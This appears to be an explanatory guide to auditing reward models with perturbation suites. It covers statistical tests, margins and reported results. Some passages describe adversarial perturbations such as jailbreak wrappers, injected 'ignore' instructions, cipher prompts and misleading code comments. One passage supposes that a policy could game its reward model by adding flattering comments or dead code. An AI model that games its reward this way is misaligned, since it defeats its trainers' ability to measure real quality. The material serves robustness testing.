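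Domain-specific changes often let us check exactly that an answer still does the same thing. Every Python answer in RewardBench ends in a return statement, so a wrong solution appended to the right one never runs. Some of these changes, such as the misleading comments, are deliberately adversarial, but they apply the same template to every reward model, unlike attacks that an algorithm optimises against a particular one.

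No transformation suits every pair. Wu and colleagues did not apply paraphrases or typing errors to maths and code, where one wrong character can change the result, and they computed the drop for each transformation only on the pairs it applied to.

They also compared rankings rather than raw scores. Putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, so a lower score may be fair. If both answers get the marks, the better one should still rank higher.

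### The Reward Auditor suite

Zang and colleagues use a shorter list of five changes to the prompt and five to the answers. They reason that users make typing errors but well-trained language models rarely do, so they put the noise in the prompt and vary only the style of the answers. This is a better default for auditing a reward model before training than putting typing errors into both answers, because a policy seldom produces such errors and a reward model may be right to penalise them.

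The table shows all ten changes applied to the egg pair. For changes to the answers, it shows only the chosen answer. The rejected answer is changed in the same way, with "fifteen" in place of "six".

| Scenario | Change | Result for the egg pair |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis formats | Adds quotation marks around the prompt | """How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?""" |
| Punctuation habits | Adds spaces around punctuation | How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk ? |
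| Irrelevant username | Appends a random Twitter name | How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk? @mQxRtuVe |
| Irrelevant web link | Appends a random link | The same question, followed by a meaningless link |
| Character noise | Replaces, swaps or deletes letters | How lonh should I biol an egg for a soft yolk? |
| Synonym transformation | Replaces key words with synonyms | Cook it for six minutes. |
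| Length extension | Expands the answer | Bring a pan of water to the boil, lower the egg in and leave it for six minutes. |
| Structured presentation | Expands the answer and adds Markdown | `**Boiling time:** six minutes, from when the egg goes in` |
| Language conversion | Translates the answer | Hiérvelo durante seis minutos. |
| Structured language conversion | Translates, expands and adds Markdown | `**Tiempo de cocción:** seis minutos, desde que el huevo entra en el agua` |

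Six minutes remains the better answer in every row. But this pair is very simple, and the same changes can introduce errors into longer answers. One of Zang and colleagues' examples of length extension starts with a correct solution to a calendar problem. The first of the month is a Monday, the twenty-third is 22 days later, and 22 days after a Monday is a Tuesday. The expanded version counts 23 days and arrives at Wednesday. If this were the chosen answer in a maths pair, the perturbation would have made it wrong, and a lower score from the reward model would be correct.

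Their example of synonym transformation has the opposite fault. The original calls the Danish dish flæskesteg roast beef, although it goes on to describe pork belly. The rewritten version calls it roasted pork belly throughout, which removes the error. If the original were the rejected answer, the rewritten version might no longer be worse than the chosen one.

### Checking that the better answer is still better

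The simplest automatic check compares the text before and after the change. A sentence encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, produces a vector $u$ for the original and a vector $v$ for the altered version. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 for three of their transformations: back-translation, transcription from speech, and word deletion. If a version fell short, they generated another, and they excluded the pair after ten failed attempts.

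A threshold like this removes garbled text, but it can easily miss a small change that matters. One of their examples asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark." and the rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one animal too many. After transcription, the chosen answer reads "Dolphin in Shark." and the rejected one lists "sharps, whales and dolphins". The rejected answer now names exactly two real animals, so it is no longer obvious which answer is better. The threshold could also miss the change to the egg question, where deleting the word "soft" barely alters the sentence but removes the reason to prefer six minutes.

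A more reliable check is to repeat whatever method established the label. The auditor can rerun the unit tests on altered code and compare the final answer of an altered maths solution with the known one, which would have caught the Wednesday error. For factual answers, a separate language model can list the claims in both versions and flag any that differ. For translations, it can translate the text back before making this comparison. The reward model under audit should not do this work, because its own errors would then affect which pairs are included.

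Human reviewers have to catch what these checks can't. They should see each altered pair without knowing which answer was originally chosen, and they need the option of declaring a tie. People also disagree about unaltered pairs, so the auditor should include some and count only the additional disagreement on altered pairs as damage. The sample has to be random, because an auditor who reviews only the pairs on which the reward model's ranking changed will remove the broken pairs that hurt the model's result and keep those that helped it.

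A small sample leaves more doubt than it seems to. Suppose reviewers find that the ranking no longer holds in 2 of 100 altered pairs. The observed rate is 2%, but the true rate in the full set could be higher. The usual one-sided 95% bound is the rate $p$ at which finding two or fewer broken pairs would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99} + 4950\,p^2(1-p)^{98} = 0.05.$$

The solution is about 0.062, so the true rate may still be about 6%.

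When a perturbation makes the rejected answer better than the chosen one, a reward model is right to prefer it, but the old label counts this as a mistake. In the worst case, reversals in 6% of pairs could lower measured ranking accuracy by six points through bad labels alone. If a share $b$ of pairs reverses at random, and the reward model judges the altered pairs with the same accuracy $a$ as the original ones, the apparent drop is $b(2a-1)$, or 4.8 points when $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 6%.

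Broken pairs also distort confidence. If a sound model's confidence in the chosen answer is 0.73 and the ranking truly reverses, its confidence in that answer falls to about 0.27. If this happens in 6% of pairs, the average confidence falls by nearly 0.03, which is more than half of a 0.05 margin.

Reviewing more pairs gives a more precise estimate of how many are broken. With 8 broken pairs out of 400, the observed rate is still 2%, but the upper bound falls to about 3.6%. If reviewers find none in 100, the upper bound is about 3%. The auditor needs a separate estimate for each perturbation, since extra spaces almost never break a pair, while lengthening an answer may often do so. Reviewing 100 pairs for each of ten perturbations, at a minute per pair, takes about 17 hours. Templated changes need only a brief look, so most of that time can go to rewritten and translated answers. When a review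 finds a broken pair, the auditor should remove both the original and the altered version, so that results before and after the perturbation cover the same pairs.

### Changes that are hard to classify

Careful reviewers may still disagree about whether the ranking should hold after some changes. The auditor should settle these cases before looking at any scores, because it is tempting to dismiss a perturbation as unfair once the reward model has failed on it.

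Lengthening an answer is a doubtful perturbation whenever it adds real content. Advice to put the egg in cold water after six minutes makes the chosen answer more useful, since it stops the yolk from setting further, but it does little for an egg that has boiled for fifteen minutes. The correct ranking stays the same, but the gap in quality grows, so a rise in the reward model's confidence would be justified. In other pairs, the added content may give the rejected answer the detail it lacked. One solution is to allow the rewriting model only to restate claims already in the answer. Another is to start from long answers and shorten them, as Liu and colleagues did, although a summary of a wrong answer can leave out the sentence that contained the error.

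Translating the answers but not the prompt can make the preference label unreliable. If a user asks in English and both answers come back in Chinese, the factually correct one is still better, but a user who can't read Chinese would have little reason to prefer it, so some loss of confidence by the reward model may be reasonable. If only the correct answer is in Chinese, the choice is between a correct answer the user can't read and a wrong one they can, and neither can safely be labelled as better. A fairer test translates the prompt along with both answers. Auditors can test unrequested changes of language separately and report the result without counting it towards suitability.

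Combined changes make the cause of a drop harder to identify. In Zang and colleagues' example of structured language conversion, the Chinese version of a sentence about the longest English word adds a comment on the complexity of the life sciences and changes "over 3.5 hours" to "about three and a half hours". A drop on this pair could come from the language, the added comment or the altered fact. Their suite also tests translation and expansion separately, which helps narrow down the cause.

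Some prompts set constraints that an otherwise harmless change can violate. If a user asks for an answer without the letter u, a synonym can break the rule, and a translation probably will. The auditor should either exclude such prompts from rewriting or use a program to check that the rewritten answer still meets the constraint.

The instructions a reward model receives also affect how its results should be interpreted. Zang and colleagues told their generative judges to ignore differences in language, length and formatting, so a judge that marks down an answer for being in Chinese has failed to follow its instructions. A discriminative reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer. If it marks down a Chinese answer to an English prompt, it may have learned a reasonable preference, since people who write in English want answers in English.

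## Measuring the drop and testing whether it is real

The auditor runs the reward model on every pair twice, before and after the pair is perturbed. To reach a verdict, the auditor needs a measure of how much the model's performance has dropped, a test of whether chance could explain the drop, and a limit on how large a drop is tolerable.

### Four measures of a drop

In the four invented pairs below, the score gap is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one.

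| Pair | Gap before | Gap after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| D | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Ranking accuracy is 75% both before and after the perturbation, because pair B changes from right to wrong and pair C from wrong to right. The share of flipped preferences is 50%, since it counts reversals in both directions. But B and C were already nearly ties, and neither measure reflects the change in pair A, where the reward model has lost most of its preference for the right answer.

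Average preference confidence falls by 0.063, mostly because of pair A. The gap in pair D shrinks by 5 points, but the Bradley-Terry formula is so flat for gaps that large that the confidence falls by only 0.05. The average gap falls by about 1.5, and pair D accounts for 85% of that drop.

The best measure depends on how the team will use the scores. In best-of-n sampling, the harm comes from flipped preferences. A team that trains a policy on raw scores should look at the score gap as well as the confidence. Confidence is a reasonable main measure because it falls before a ranking flips, and a few pairs with huge gaps can't dominate the average.

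The shift in a single answer's raw score is harder to interpret. A perturbation to the prompt may lower both answers' scores by 3 points without affecting training, because any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The shift is informative when the perturbation changes only the answer, since it then compares two answers to the same prompt. If adding Markdown raises an answer's score by 1 point, the reward model prefers the Markdown version with a confidence of 0.73. An auditor can find a style bonus this way even when both answers in a pair have the new style and the bonus cancels out of the confidence.

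Zang and colleagues compared the change in accuracy with the size of the confidence drop in their 26 reward models. Across 50 combinations of perturbation and subject area, the rank correlation ranged from −0.50 to 0.67, with many values close to zero. They conclude that the two measures capture different signals. This is probably true, but accuracy on the code pairs and most of the maths pairs changed by only a few points, which makes any correlation there hard to detect. The most extreme case is SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a model trained with DPO. Putting quotation marks around the prompt changed its accuracy on chat pairs by 51 percentage points but barely changed its average confidence. An auditor who sees this kind of mismatch should check the scoring code and read some individual pairs before trusting either number.

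### How the score scale affects confidence

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive constant leaves its rankings unchanged, but it can greatly change the measured drop in confidence. Suppose typing errors shrink every score gap to a tenth of its size, as in the egg example. The table shows the result for four reward models that differ only in the scale of their scores.

| Gap before | Gap after | Drop in confidence |
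|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | less than 0.001 |

With a margin of 0.05, the models with the smallest and largest scales would pass and the other two would fail, although all four lost the same share of their preference. On the smallest scale, confidence starts too close to 0.50 to fall much. On the largest, it is saturated before and after the perturbation. Generative judges can also saturate if they put almost all the probability on one letter.

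To compare reward models fairly, the auditor can first calibrate them by dividing each model's scores by a constant, chosen so that when the model gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being better, it is right about 80% of the time. The auditor should choose the constant using unaltered pairs and then apply it to both the unaltered and the perturbed pairs. Fitting a new constant to the perturbed pairs would hide part of the drop.

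### Reward Auditor's test, step by step

Reward Auditor is the test that Zang and colleagues built around confidence. For one perturbation and $N$ pairs, it works as follows.

1. For each pair, subtract the confidence after the perturbation from the confidence before it. This gives the drop $\Delta_i = M_i - M'_i$.
2. Calculate the mean drop $\bar\Delta$ and the standard deviation of the drops, $s_\Delta$.
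3. Divide the mean by the standard deviation to get the effect size, $\hat e = \bar\Delta / s_\Delta$. Multiply this by $\sqrt N$ to get the t statistic, $\hat t = \bar\Delta / (s_\Delta/\sqrt N)$.
4. Give every drop a plus or minus sign at random, with equal chances, and calculate t again. Do this $B$ times.
5. Count how many of the $B$ random results are at least as large as the observed t. If the count is $c$, the p-value is $\hat p = (c+1)/(B+1)$.
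6. Repeat the test for the other perturbations and correct for the number of tests.
7. Reject the model's suitability if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds the margin.

If typing errors have no systematic effect on the reward model's confidence, a drop of 0.08 on one pair could just as easily have been a rise of 0.08. Randomly flipping the signs of these changes therefore shows what average drops chance alone would produce. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

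Without the added 1 in the p-value, an auditor could report $p = 0$, as if chance could never produce the result. The plain fraction $c/B$ also gives slightly too many false alarms. With 100 random flips and a 5% threshold, the false alarm rate is 5.9%, whereas the corrected formula keeps it just under 5%. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so an auditor needs thousands of flips to get a very small one. The extra flips take little computing time because they reuse the reward model's existing scores.

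Comparing each pair with itself makes the test far more sensitive. Some pairs are easy and others hard, so confidence varies a great deal between pairs, but most of this variation disappears when the auditor subtracts one version of a pair from the other. If confidence has a standard deviation $\sigma$ both before and after, and the two sets of values have a correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the drops is

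$$s_\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.95$, this is 0.079. An auditor who used separate sets of pairs for the original and perturbed tests would need twenty times as many pairs in each set to estimate the drop as precisely.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, as when an auditor splits a four-answer question into three pairs, they should all get the same random sign.

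### A worked example

Suppose six pairs have confidence drops of 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, −0.02, 0.08 and 0.01. The negative value is a small rise in confidence. The mean drop is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.077, so the effect size is 0.90 and t is 2.21.

Six drops have only $2^6 = 64$ possible sign patterns, so random sampling is unnecessary. Flipping signs doesn't change the squares of the drops, so the patterns with the largest totals also have the largest t. The observed total is 0.42. Making all six drops positive gives 0.46, and making only the 0.01 drop negative gives 0.44. Every other pattern totals less than 0.42, so three of the 64 patterns, including the observed one, have totals of at least 0.42. The p-value is 3/64, or 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

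### Correcting for many scenarios

An auditor who tests ten harmless perturbations at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the drops an auditor declares real. The auditor sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k / L$, where $\alpha$ is the share the auditor will accept, usually 0.05. The auditor then declares the drops with the $k$ smallest p-values real.

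If the six-pair result is one of ten tests and the other nine are not significant, its p-value must be at most 0.05 × 1/10, or 0.005, to count as significant. Its p-value of 0.047 is too high. No result from six pairs could pass, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. Getting below 0.005 takes at least eight pairs.

Zang and colleagues use a group-aware version of the procedure, because a reward model may be sensitive to changes in the answers but not to changes in the prompt. Each test gets a weight $\hat w_i$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the perturbation is harmless. The number of findings is

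$$\hat k = \max\left\{k : \#\left\{i : \hat p_i \le \frac{\alpha k}{L\,\hat w_i}\right\} \ge k\right\}.$$

A group where drops are common gets a low weight, which raises the threshold and makes it easier to declare other drops in that group. Suppose the five changes to the answers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.60, and the five changes to the prompt have p-values of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The ordinary procedure declares three drops.

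A simple way to choose the weights is to double the share of p-values above 0.5 in each group, because about half the p-values for harmless perturbations should be above 0.5. This gives 0.4 for the answers and 0.8 for the prompts. With $k = 4$, the threshold for the answers is 0.05 × 4/(10 × 0.4), or 0.05, so the p-value of 0.030 becomes a fourth finding.

The weights would not make the six-pair result significant. That would require a weight below about 0.11, which is hard to justify when every other perturbation in the group looks harmless.

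Zang and colleagues cite a theorem that the group-aware procedure controls false findings, but the theorem guarantees very little for an audit of this size. Its bound on the share of findings that are false contains extra terms that become small only with many tests. With ten tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound can't be lower than about 0.9. The procedure may still work well with ten tests, but showing this would require simulation. The ordinary procedure is easier to defend, because its guarantee holds exactly for independent tests and for some kinds of positively dependent ones.

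Either correction also makes real drops easier to miss. On the chat pairs from RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 lost confidence under all ten perturbations, but none of the drops counted as significant. Four of them had effect sizes between 0.17 and 0.19. By a normal approximation, each of those four would be significant at the 5% level if tested alone, but none is after the ordinary correction. A team deciding whether to train on a reward model may care more about missed faults than false alarms, so it should look at the uncorrected results too.

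### Why Reward Auditor avoids the ordinary t-test

The ordinary paired t-test computes its p-value by assuming that the drops are normally distributed. This assumption often fails because confidence lies between 0 and 1, and a perturbation may badly affect a few pairs while barely changing the rest. Zang and colleagues checked the assumption for 26 reward models under each of ten perturbations, using a standard test of skewness and tail weight. The drops departed significantly from a normal distribution in about 180 of the 260 cases.

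They then compared the p-values from the sign-flip test and the t-test with those from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the drops and doesn't assume normality. The sign-flip p-values had rank correlations above 0.85 with Wilcoxon's for all ten perturbations. The t-test's ranged from −0.02 to 0.71, so they concluded that the t-test is unreliable.

Non-normality is unlikely to explain such a large difference. For a given number of pairs, the t-test's p-value depends only on t. With more than a hundred pairs, the sign-flip p-value also depends almost entirely on t, so both methods should rank the reward models in nearly the same order. The difference may arise because the t-test was two-sided and the other tests were one-sided. A large rise in confidence would then have a tiny p-value in the t-test and one close to 1 in the others.

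Even with the six pairs above, the ordinary one-sided t-test gives a p-value of 0.039, close to the 0.047 from the sign flips. The sign-flip test is still a better default, since it takes almost no effort and matters most when there are few pairs. But a team with 129 pairs would seldom reach a different conclusion with the t-test.

The choice of statistic within the sign-flip test makes little difference either. Zang and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.95 between p-values based on the mean, the t statistic and a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme drops. The p-values for the mean and the t statistic must agree, because the two statistics always rank the sign patterns in the same order.

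### How many pairs an audit needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real drop of a given size. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs that gives 80% power is approximately

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{e}\right)^2,$$

where $e$ is the true effect size. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If the p-value has to reach 0.005, as it may after correction for ten tests, 2.576 replaces 1.645.

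The table applies the formula to the subsets of RM-Bench that Zang and colleagues used.

| Subset | Pairs | Effect size needed at 0.05 | Effect size needed at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Code | 228 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Maths | 529 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

An auditor needs about 620 pairs to detect an effect size of 0.10 with 80% power, or about 1,170 at the stricter threshold. The chat subset is far too small, so a non-significant result there does little to rule out weak effects.

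Whether a weak effect matters depends on the spread of the drops. An effect size of 0.22 is an average drop of only 0.017 if the standard deviation is 0.077, but 0.055 if the standard deviation is 0.25, which exceeds a margin of 0.05. The auditor can estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot, divide the smallest drop worth detecting by that estimate, and put the resulting effect size into the formula.

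New labelled pairs are expensive, but the auditor can gain some statistical power without them. Random typing errors add noise to the drops because they may hit an important word in one version of a prompt and a trivial word in another. The auditor can generate five versions of each prompt and average the drops within each pair before running the test. This reduces the noise from the typing errors but not the differences between pairs.

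### What the sign flips assume

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. In the preprint of Reward Auditor, it was that confidence has the same distribution before and after the perturbation. In the version that Zang and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, it is that the average drop is zero, although an appendix still defends the earlier hypothesis. Suppose a perturbation raises confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 in half of the pairs and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 in the rest. The new hypothesis is true because the average drop is zero, but the old one is false because the distribution has changed.

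Flipping signs is justified only if the drops are symmetric around zero, so that a fall of any size is as likely as a rise of the same size. An average of zero isn't enough. The published version adds symmetry as an assumption, but it can easily fail. For example, a perturbation might lower confidence by 0.01 in 90% of cases and raise it by 0.09 in the other 10%, for an average drop of zero. A sample of six pairs then has a 53% chance of containing only the small drops, in which case the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1/64. More than half of such audits would therefore report an average drop that doesn't exist.

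Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 129 pairs, the false alarm rate in this example is about 9% instead of 5%. If the skew runs the other way, with many tiny rises and a few large drops, the false alarm rate falls below 5%, but real average drops become harder to detect. An auditor should therefore plot the drops before relying on the p-value.

The test is also one-sided, so it ignores any perturbation that raises confidence. Zang and colleagues argue that such a perturbation poses no risk that needs fixing. This argument is reasonable for typing errors in the prompt but weak for changes of style, because the result depends on which style the auditor treats as the original. When Zang and colleagues expanded both answers to harmful prompts and added Markdown, the reward model ArmoRM became much more confident in the right answer, with an effect size of −1.89. An auditor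 who started from the Markdown answers and converted them to plain text would have found an equally large drop. In either case, the reward model's judgement depends heavily on format, and a policy may produce answers in both formats.

A two-sided test would detect such cases, with slightly less power. With 129 pairs, the effect size needed for 80% power rises from 0.22 to 0.25. Opposite shifts within one perturbation can still cancel, so the average absolute change is also worth reporting.

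### Testing for suitability

Failing to find a drop doesn't prove that a reward model is suitable. If each of the six drops in the worked example were 0.05 smaller, the average drop would be 0.02, with the same spread. Of the 64 sign patterns, 20 would then give an average at least that large, so the p-value would be 0.31 and the drop would not be statistically significant. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average drop, using the t distribution, would be 0.084, so the data would be compatible with a drop well above a margin of 0.05. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, an auditor could help a reward model pass by using very few pairs.

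A non-inferiority test avoids this by assuming that the model does too much worse unless the data show otherwise. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, on new, unlabelled user data. The method estimates how often the classifier is right from features of the classifier's output. The null hypothesis is that accuracy on the user data is more than a margin $m$ below accuracy on the labelled test data. The method declares the classifier suitable only if the data reject that hypothesis, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

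Zang and colleagues cite this work and define suitability in a similar way, but their test starts by assuming that the perturbation is harmless. For a reward model audit, the non-inferiority hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta] \ge m \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1:\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta] < m.$$

The auditor calculates the upper bound

$$U = \bar\Delta + t_{0.95,\,N-1}\,\frac{s_\Delta}{\sqrt N}$$

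and declares the model suitable if $U$ is below $m$. The multiplier $t_{0.95,\,N-1}$ is 2.015 for six pairs and about 1.66 for 129. A lower bound, with a minus sign in place of the plus, shows whether the drop is clearly too large. If the margin lies between the two bounds, the result is inconclusive.

The next table uses a margin of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.077 throughout.

| Average drop | Pairs | Is there evidence of any drop? | Lower and upper bounds | Verdict |
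|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 6 | yes, barely | 0.006 and 0.134 | inconclusive |
| 0.02 | 6 | no | −0.044 and 0.084 | inconclusive |
| 0.02 | 129 | yes | 0.009 and 0.031 | suitable |
| 0.07 | 129 | yes | 0.059 and 0.081 | unsuitable |

The drop in the third row is real but small enough to tolerate. In the first row, the model would fail Reward Auditor's rule before any correction for multiple tests, although the true drop could easily be below the margin.

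An audit is simpler than the problem Pouget and colleagues address, because an auditor with labelled pairs can measure the drop in confidence directly. Pouget and colleagues have to compare two separate sets of examples, so they use an unpaired t-test and lose the benefit of pairing. They also have to estimate correctness without labels. If these estimates are biased by different amounts on the two datasets, they need to adjust the margin, and their guarantee doesn't hold without good calibration.

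A team that requires a reward model to pass a non-inferiority test for each of ten perturbations can run every test at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. A model that is unsuitable under even one perturbation has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten. But requiring ten passes also makes a good model more likely to fail. If its true average drop is 0.02 under every perturbation and the tests are independent, the team needs about 90 pairs per test to give it an 80% chance of passing all ten, compared with just over 40 for a single test.

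Pouget and colleagues also discuss an extension to equivalence testing, which requires evidence that a model's performance has not moved far in either direction. In a reward model audit, this would detect the large rises in confidence that a one-sided test misses.

These tests check the average drop, so a model that passes may still fail badly on a few prompts. If confidence falls by 0.9 on one pair in fifty and stays the same on the rest, the average drop is only 0.018. The auditor can set a separate limit on the share of pairs that lose more than, say, 0.2. Even if none of 129 pairs loses that much, the 95% upper bound on the true share is 2.3%.

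### Choosing the margin

Zang and colleagues define the margin as a difference in probability, but their decision rule compares it with the effect size, which is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. An average drop of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.077 is within a margin of 0.05 by their definition, but its effect size is 0.26, so their rule would reject the model if the drop were significant. The rule is too strict because the standard deviation can't meaningfully exceed 1, so the effect size of a positive drop is always at least as large as the drop itself. An auditor who wants to compare effect sizes should first divide the margin by the standard deviation, which turns 0.05 into 0.65 here.

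An effect size can also make a trivial drop look serious. If pairs lose an average of 0.001 of confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the effect size is 1. A margin in units of confidence is therefore easier to interpret, if the auditor has calibrated the scores.

In their policy-training experiment, Zang and colleagues set the margin to the largest effect size among the ten reward models that was not statistically significant, rather than fixing it beforehand. A margin chosen this way depends on sample size. With more pairs, smaller effects become significant and the margin shrinks, even though the team's tolerance for risk has not changed.

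A better way to set the margin for an acceptable drop is to decide what share of the reward model's advantage over chance the team is prepared to lose. A confidence of 0.50 is no better than a coin toss, so a model that averages 0.75 on the original pairs has an advantage of 0.25. If the team wants to keep at least 80% of that advantage, the margin is 0.05. For a model that starts at 0.55, the same rule gives a margin of 0.01. The 80% figure is a judgement, but it lets the team apply one standard to strong and weak models.

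Pairs that the perturbation has broken can use up part of the margin even when the reward model is sound. Removing those pairs is better than widening the margin, because a wider margin also lets real faults pass.

A team can accept a larger drop under a perturbation that is rare in use and affects only the prompt. If 5% of prompts contain a stray link and confidence falls by 0.2 on those, the average drop over all prompts is 0.01. The same allowance isn't safe for perturbations that change the answers. Markdown may be rare in the starting policy's answers, but training can make it common if the reward model scores it too high.

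## What audits of existing reward models have found

Two large audits have tested published reward models with the suites described above. Wu and colleagues measured how much ranking accuracy ten models lost, and Zang and colleagues tested 26 models for drops in preference confidence. Every model had some weakness, but the kind of weakness found depended on the model, the test pairs and the measure.

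### Accuracy losses on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues took their models from the top of the RewardBench ranking on 2 December 2024. Seven are discriminative reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are generative judges, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion.

With each transformation weighted equally, the ten models lost an average of about 9 points of accuracy under controlled changes, 9 under naturalistic ones and 19 under domain-specific ones. These averages combine very different results, as a selection shows (negative losses are gains in accuracy).

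| Transformation | Average loss (points) | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web link added | 0 | −5 | 2 |
| "# bad" on every line of both Python answers | 2 | −22 | 20 |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 5 | −6 | 17 |
| Chosen answer placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 17 | 3 | 43 |
| One of the four jailbreaks, wrapped around a safety prompt | 20 | 1 | 79 |
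| Prompt in cipher, letters shifted by two | 26 | 7 | 73 |
| Each Python answer followed by the other answer's code | 48 | 17 | 78 |
| "# bad" on the right Python answer, "# good" on the wrong one | 59 | 35 | 86 |

Adding quotation marks, extra spaces, usernames or links never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 2 points. Paraphrasing lowered it by 8 to 16 points for seven of the ten models. Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks that the paraphrases kept their meaning, so some of that drop may come from wrong labels. If paraphrasing reversed the true ranking in 6% of pairs, the wrong labels would account for about 5 points. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets lowered accuracy by 20 to 39 points for eight models, although a human reader sees almost no difference.

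A reward model with an accuracy below 50% does worse than guessing, since it favours the wrong answer more often than the right one. Among the controlled and domain-specific changes, this happened in 23 of 180 combinations of model and transformation, and 15 of the 23 came from the last two rows of the table. The smallest model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, fell from 96% to 10% when comments called the right code bad and the wrong code good. It still scored 90% when both answers contained the same "# bad" comment. A bias that affects both answers cancels out, so the model's reaction to the comments is visible only when they differ.

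Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2's accuracy fell from 93% to 15% when each answer ended with the other answer's code. A model that judged each answer by its last piece of code would fall to 7%, so this model probably relied on a similar shortcut. Few users will append dead code to an answer, but a policy under training could learn to add flattering comments or a second solution, which is often easier than making the first solution correct.

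Neither a model's size nor its type ensured that it resisted jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter judge Self-taught-evaluator fell from 91% to 8% under one jailbreak and to 12% under another, while Skywork-Critic, a judge of the same size, lost at most 3 points under any jailbreak. Among the discriminative models, GRM-Llama3.2-3B lost at most 2 points to jailbreaks, while its 8-billion-parameter relative lost between 31 and 50. These two models differ in base model as well as size.

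The transformations also changed the models' ranking. The discriminative model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some transformations that did not change accuracy still shifted the raw scores substantially, which Wu and colleagues think may make training unstable.

The results for QRM-Llama3.1-8B look odd. Its accuracy started at only 71% and often improved under noise. A random username raised it to 80%, and "# bad" comments on both Python answers raised it from 70% to 91%. Wu and colleagues average over pairs differently from RewardBench, but that doesn't obviously explain why a model from the top of the ranking started about 20 points behind most of the others. The input format may not have suited the model. An auditor who sees accuracy rise with noise should check for a fault in the set-up before concluding that the model is robust.

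### Reward Auditor's results on chat questions

Zang and colleagues tested 21 discriminative reward models, three generative judges and two models trained with DPO. They used RM-Bench for their main results and repeated the chat audit with pairs from RewardBench. The table shows how many models had a significant drop in confidence under each change.

| Change | RM-Bench chat | RewardBench chat |
|---|---|---|
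| Quotation marks around the prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Extra spaces in the prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Username after the prompt | 12 | 11 |
| Web link after the prompt | 13 | 8 |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 | 9 |
| Longer answers | 4 | 20 |
| Longer answers with Markdown | 9 | 21 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 20 | 19 |
| Translated answers | 22 | 22 |
| Translated, longer answers with Markdown | 11 | 19 |

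Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on RM-Bench under both prompt changes and answer changes, but their published results show significant drops under both for only 15. Another seven had significant drops only under answer changes, for a total of 22 models with a significant drop. These counts include significant drops of any size, because the audit set no margin for RM-Bench.

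Changes to the answers caused more significant drops (66) than changes to the prompt (41), but almost all of the difference came from synonyms and translation. The other three answer changes caused a significant drop in 31% of cases, about the same as the prompt changes (32%).

Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely more on matching words than on meaning. The synonym results support this better than the translation results, since a Chinese answer to an English question may deserve a lower score. Translation harmed half as many models when the rewriting also added length and Markdown, so one can't predict the effect of a combined change by adding up the effects of its parts.

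Overall, RewardBench produced more significant drops in confidence than RM-Bench, but only for changes to the answers. The largest difference was for longer answers, which lowered the confidence of 20 models on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench. Zang and colleagues think RewardBench may contain more conversations that call for long or structured answers.

Another explanation is that RewardBench often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak one's, so the better answer may start out longer and better organised. When one language model expands both answers, that advantage disappears, and a reward model that relied on it loses confidence. The advantage is smaller in RM-Bench because GPT-4o wrote both of its chat answers. If this is right, the drops on RewardBench show how much the reward models depended on style in the original pairs.

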